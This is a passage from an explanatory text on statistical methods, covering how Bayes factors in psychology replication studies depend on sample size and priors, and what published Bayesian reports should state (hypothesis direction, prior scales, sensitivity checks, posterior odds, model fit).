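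The replications often failed to provide strong evidence either. Among the 72 replications, 27 had a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3, and 25 favoured the null by less than 10 to 1. The replication teams had chosen samples large enough to detect effects of the size originally reported. Publication bias had probably inflated those effects, leaving the samples too small to detect the true ones. When only one study in a pair gave strong evidence, it was always the one with the larger sample.

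Etz and Vandekerckhove conclude that small samples and publication bias can explain the results without hidden differences between the studies, but their analysis does not rule out such differences. They also report that 75% of the pairs gave similar amounts of evidence, but in 46 of those 54 pairs neither study gave strong evidence.

The absence of strong evidence for the null depends partly on the prior. Under the unit-information prior, 100 measurements can favor the null by at most 10 to 1, and a comparison of two equal groups needs about 400 people to reach that ratio. In an earlier analysis, Etz instead used the original study's posterior distribution as the prior under H1, and about 20% of the replications then gave strong evidence for the null. That analysis compares an effect of zero with one about as large as the original study suggested. *Replication Bayes factors from evidence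 updating* (Ly, Etz and colleagues, 2018) develops this approach into a general measure of what a replication adds to the original data.

A failed replication is therefore often good evidence against an effect as large as the published one, but weak evidence that there is no effect at all.

### What a reader needs

Readers need to know which two hypotheses a published Bayes factor compares before they can use it. In one study that Wong and colleagues found, the researchers had predicted that nicotine would make pupils smaller, but their Bayes factor compared "no difference" with a difference in either direction. The usual correction for a p-value is to halve it. With a symmetric prior, testing only the predicted direction could at most double BF10, and could bring it close to zero if the effect went the other way.

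The report also has to give the full prior under each hypothesis, including its width, and preferably explain the choice. Readers can't reproduce the result from "a Cauchy prior" without its scale. Kruschke cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian analyses in which 56% omitted such details.

A report should also make the direction of the ratio clear. One article in Tendeiro et al.'s sample gave "BF = .42" with no subscript. If this is BF10, the data favour the null by 2.4 to 1, and if it is BF01, they favour the alternative by the same amount.

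Readers also need a sensitivity check, but only 26 of the 167 articles mentioned one. Tendeiro et al. demonstrate one with a comparison of 110 American undergraduates and 104 other Western adults, using a questionnaire about thinking styles linked to depression. The p-value was 0.27. With a Cauchy prior of scale 0.707 on the standardised difference, the data favoured "no difference" by 3.7 to 1, and scales from 0.5 to 1.5 gave ratios from about 3 to 7. They also reported the estimated difference, 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.42, which shows readers that a moderate difference is still possible.

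Readers can then apply their own prior odds. Someone who began with even odds would give "no difference" a probability of 79%, and someone who began 80% sure of a difference would give "no difference" 48%. Kruschke recommends that researchers report posterior probabilities for a range of prior probabilities, along with the lowest prior probability that would take a hypothesis's posterior probability past a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 95%, a BF10 of 10 is enough only for people who gave H1 a prior probability of at least 66%.

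Finally, a report needs a check of absolute fit, since the better of two hypotheses can still describe the data badly. In the questionnaire example, both hypotheses assume that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each group. The observed standard deviations, 0.84 and 0.92, are reasonably close, but checking whether the scores are roughly normal would require the individual scores.
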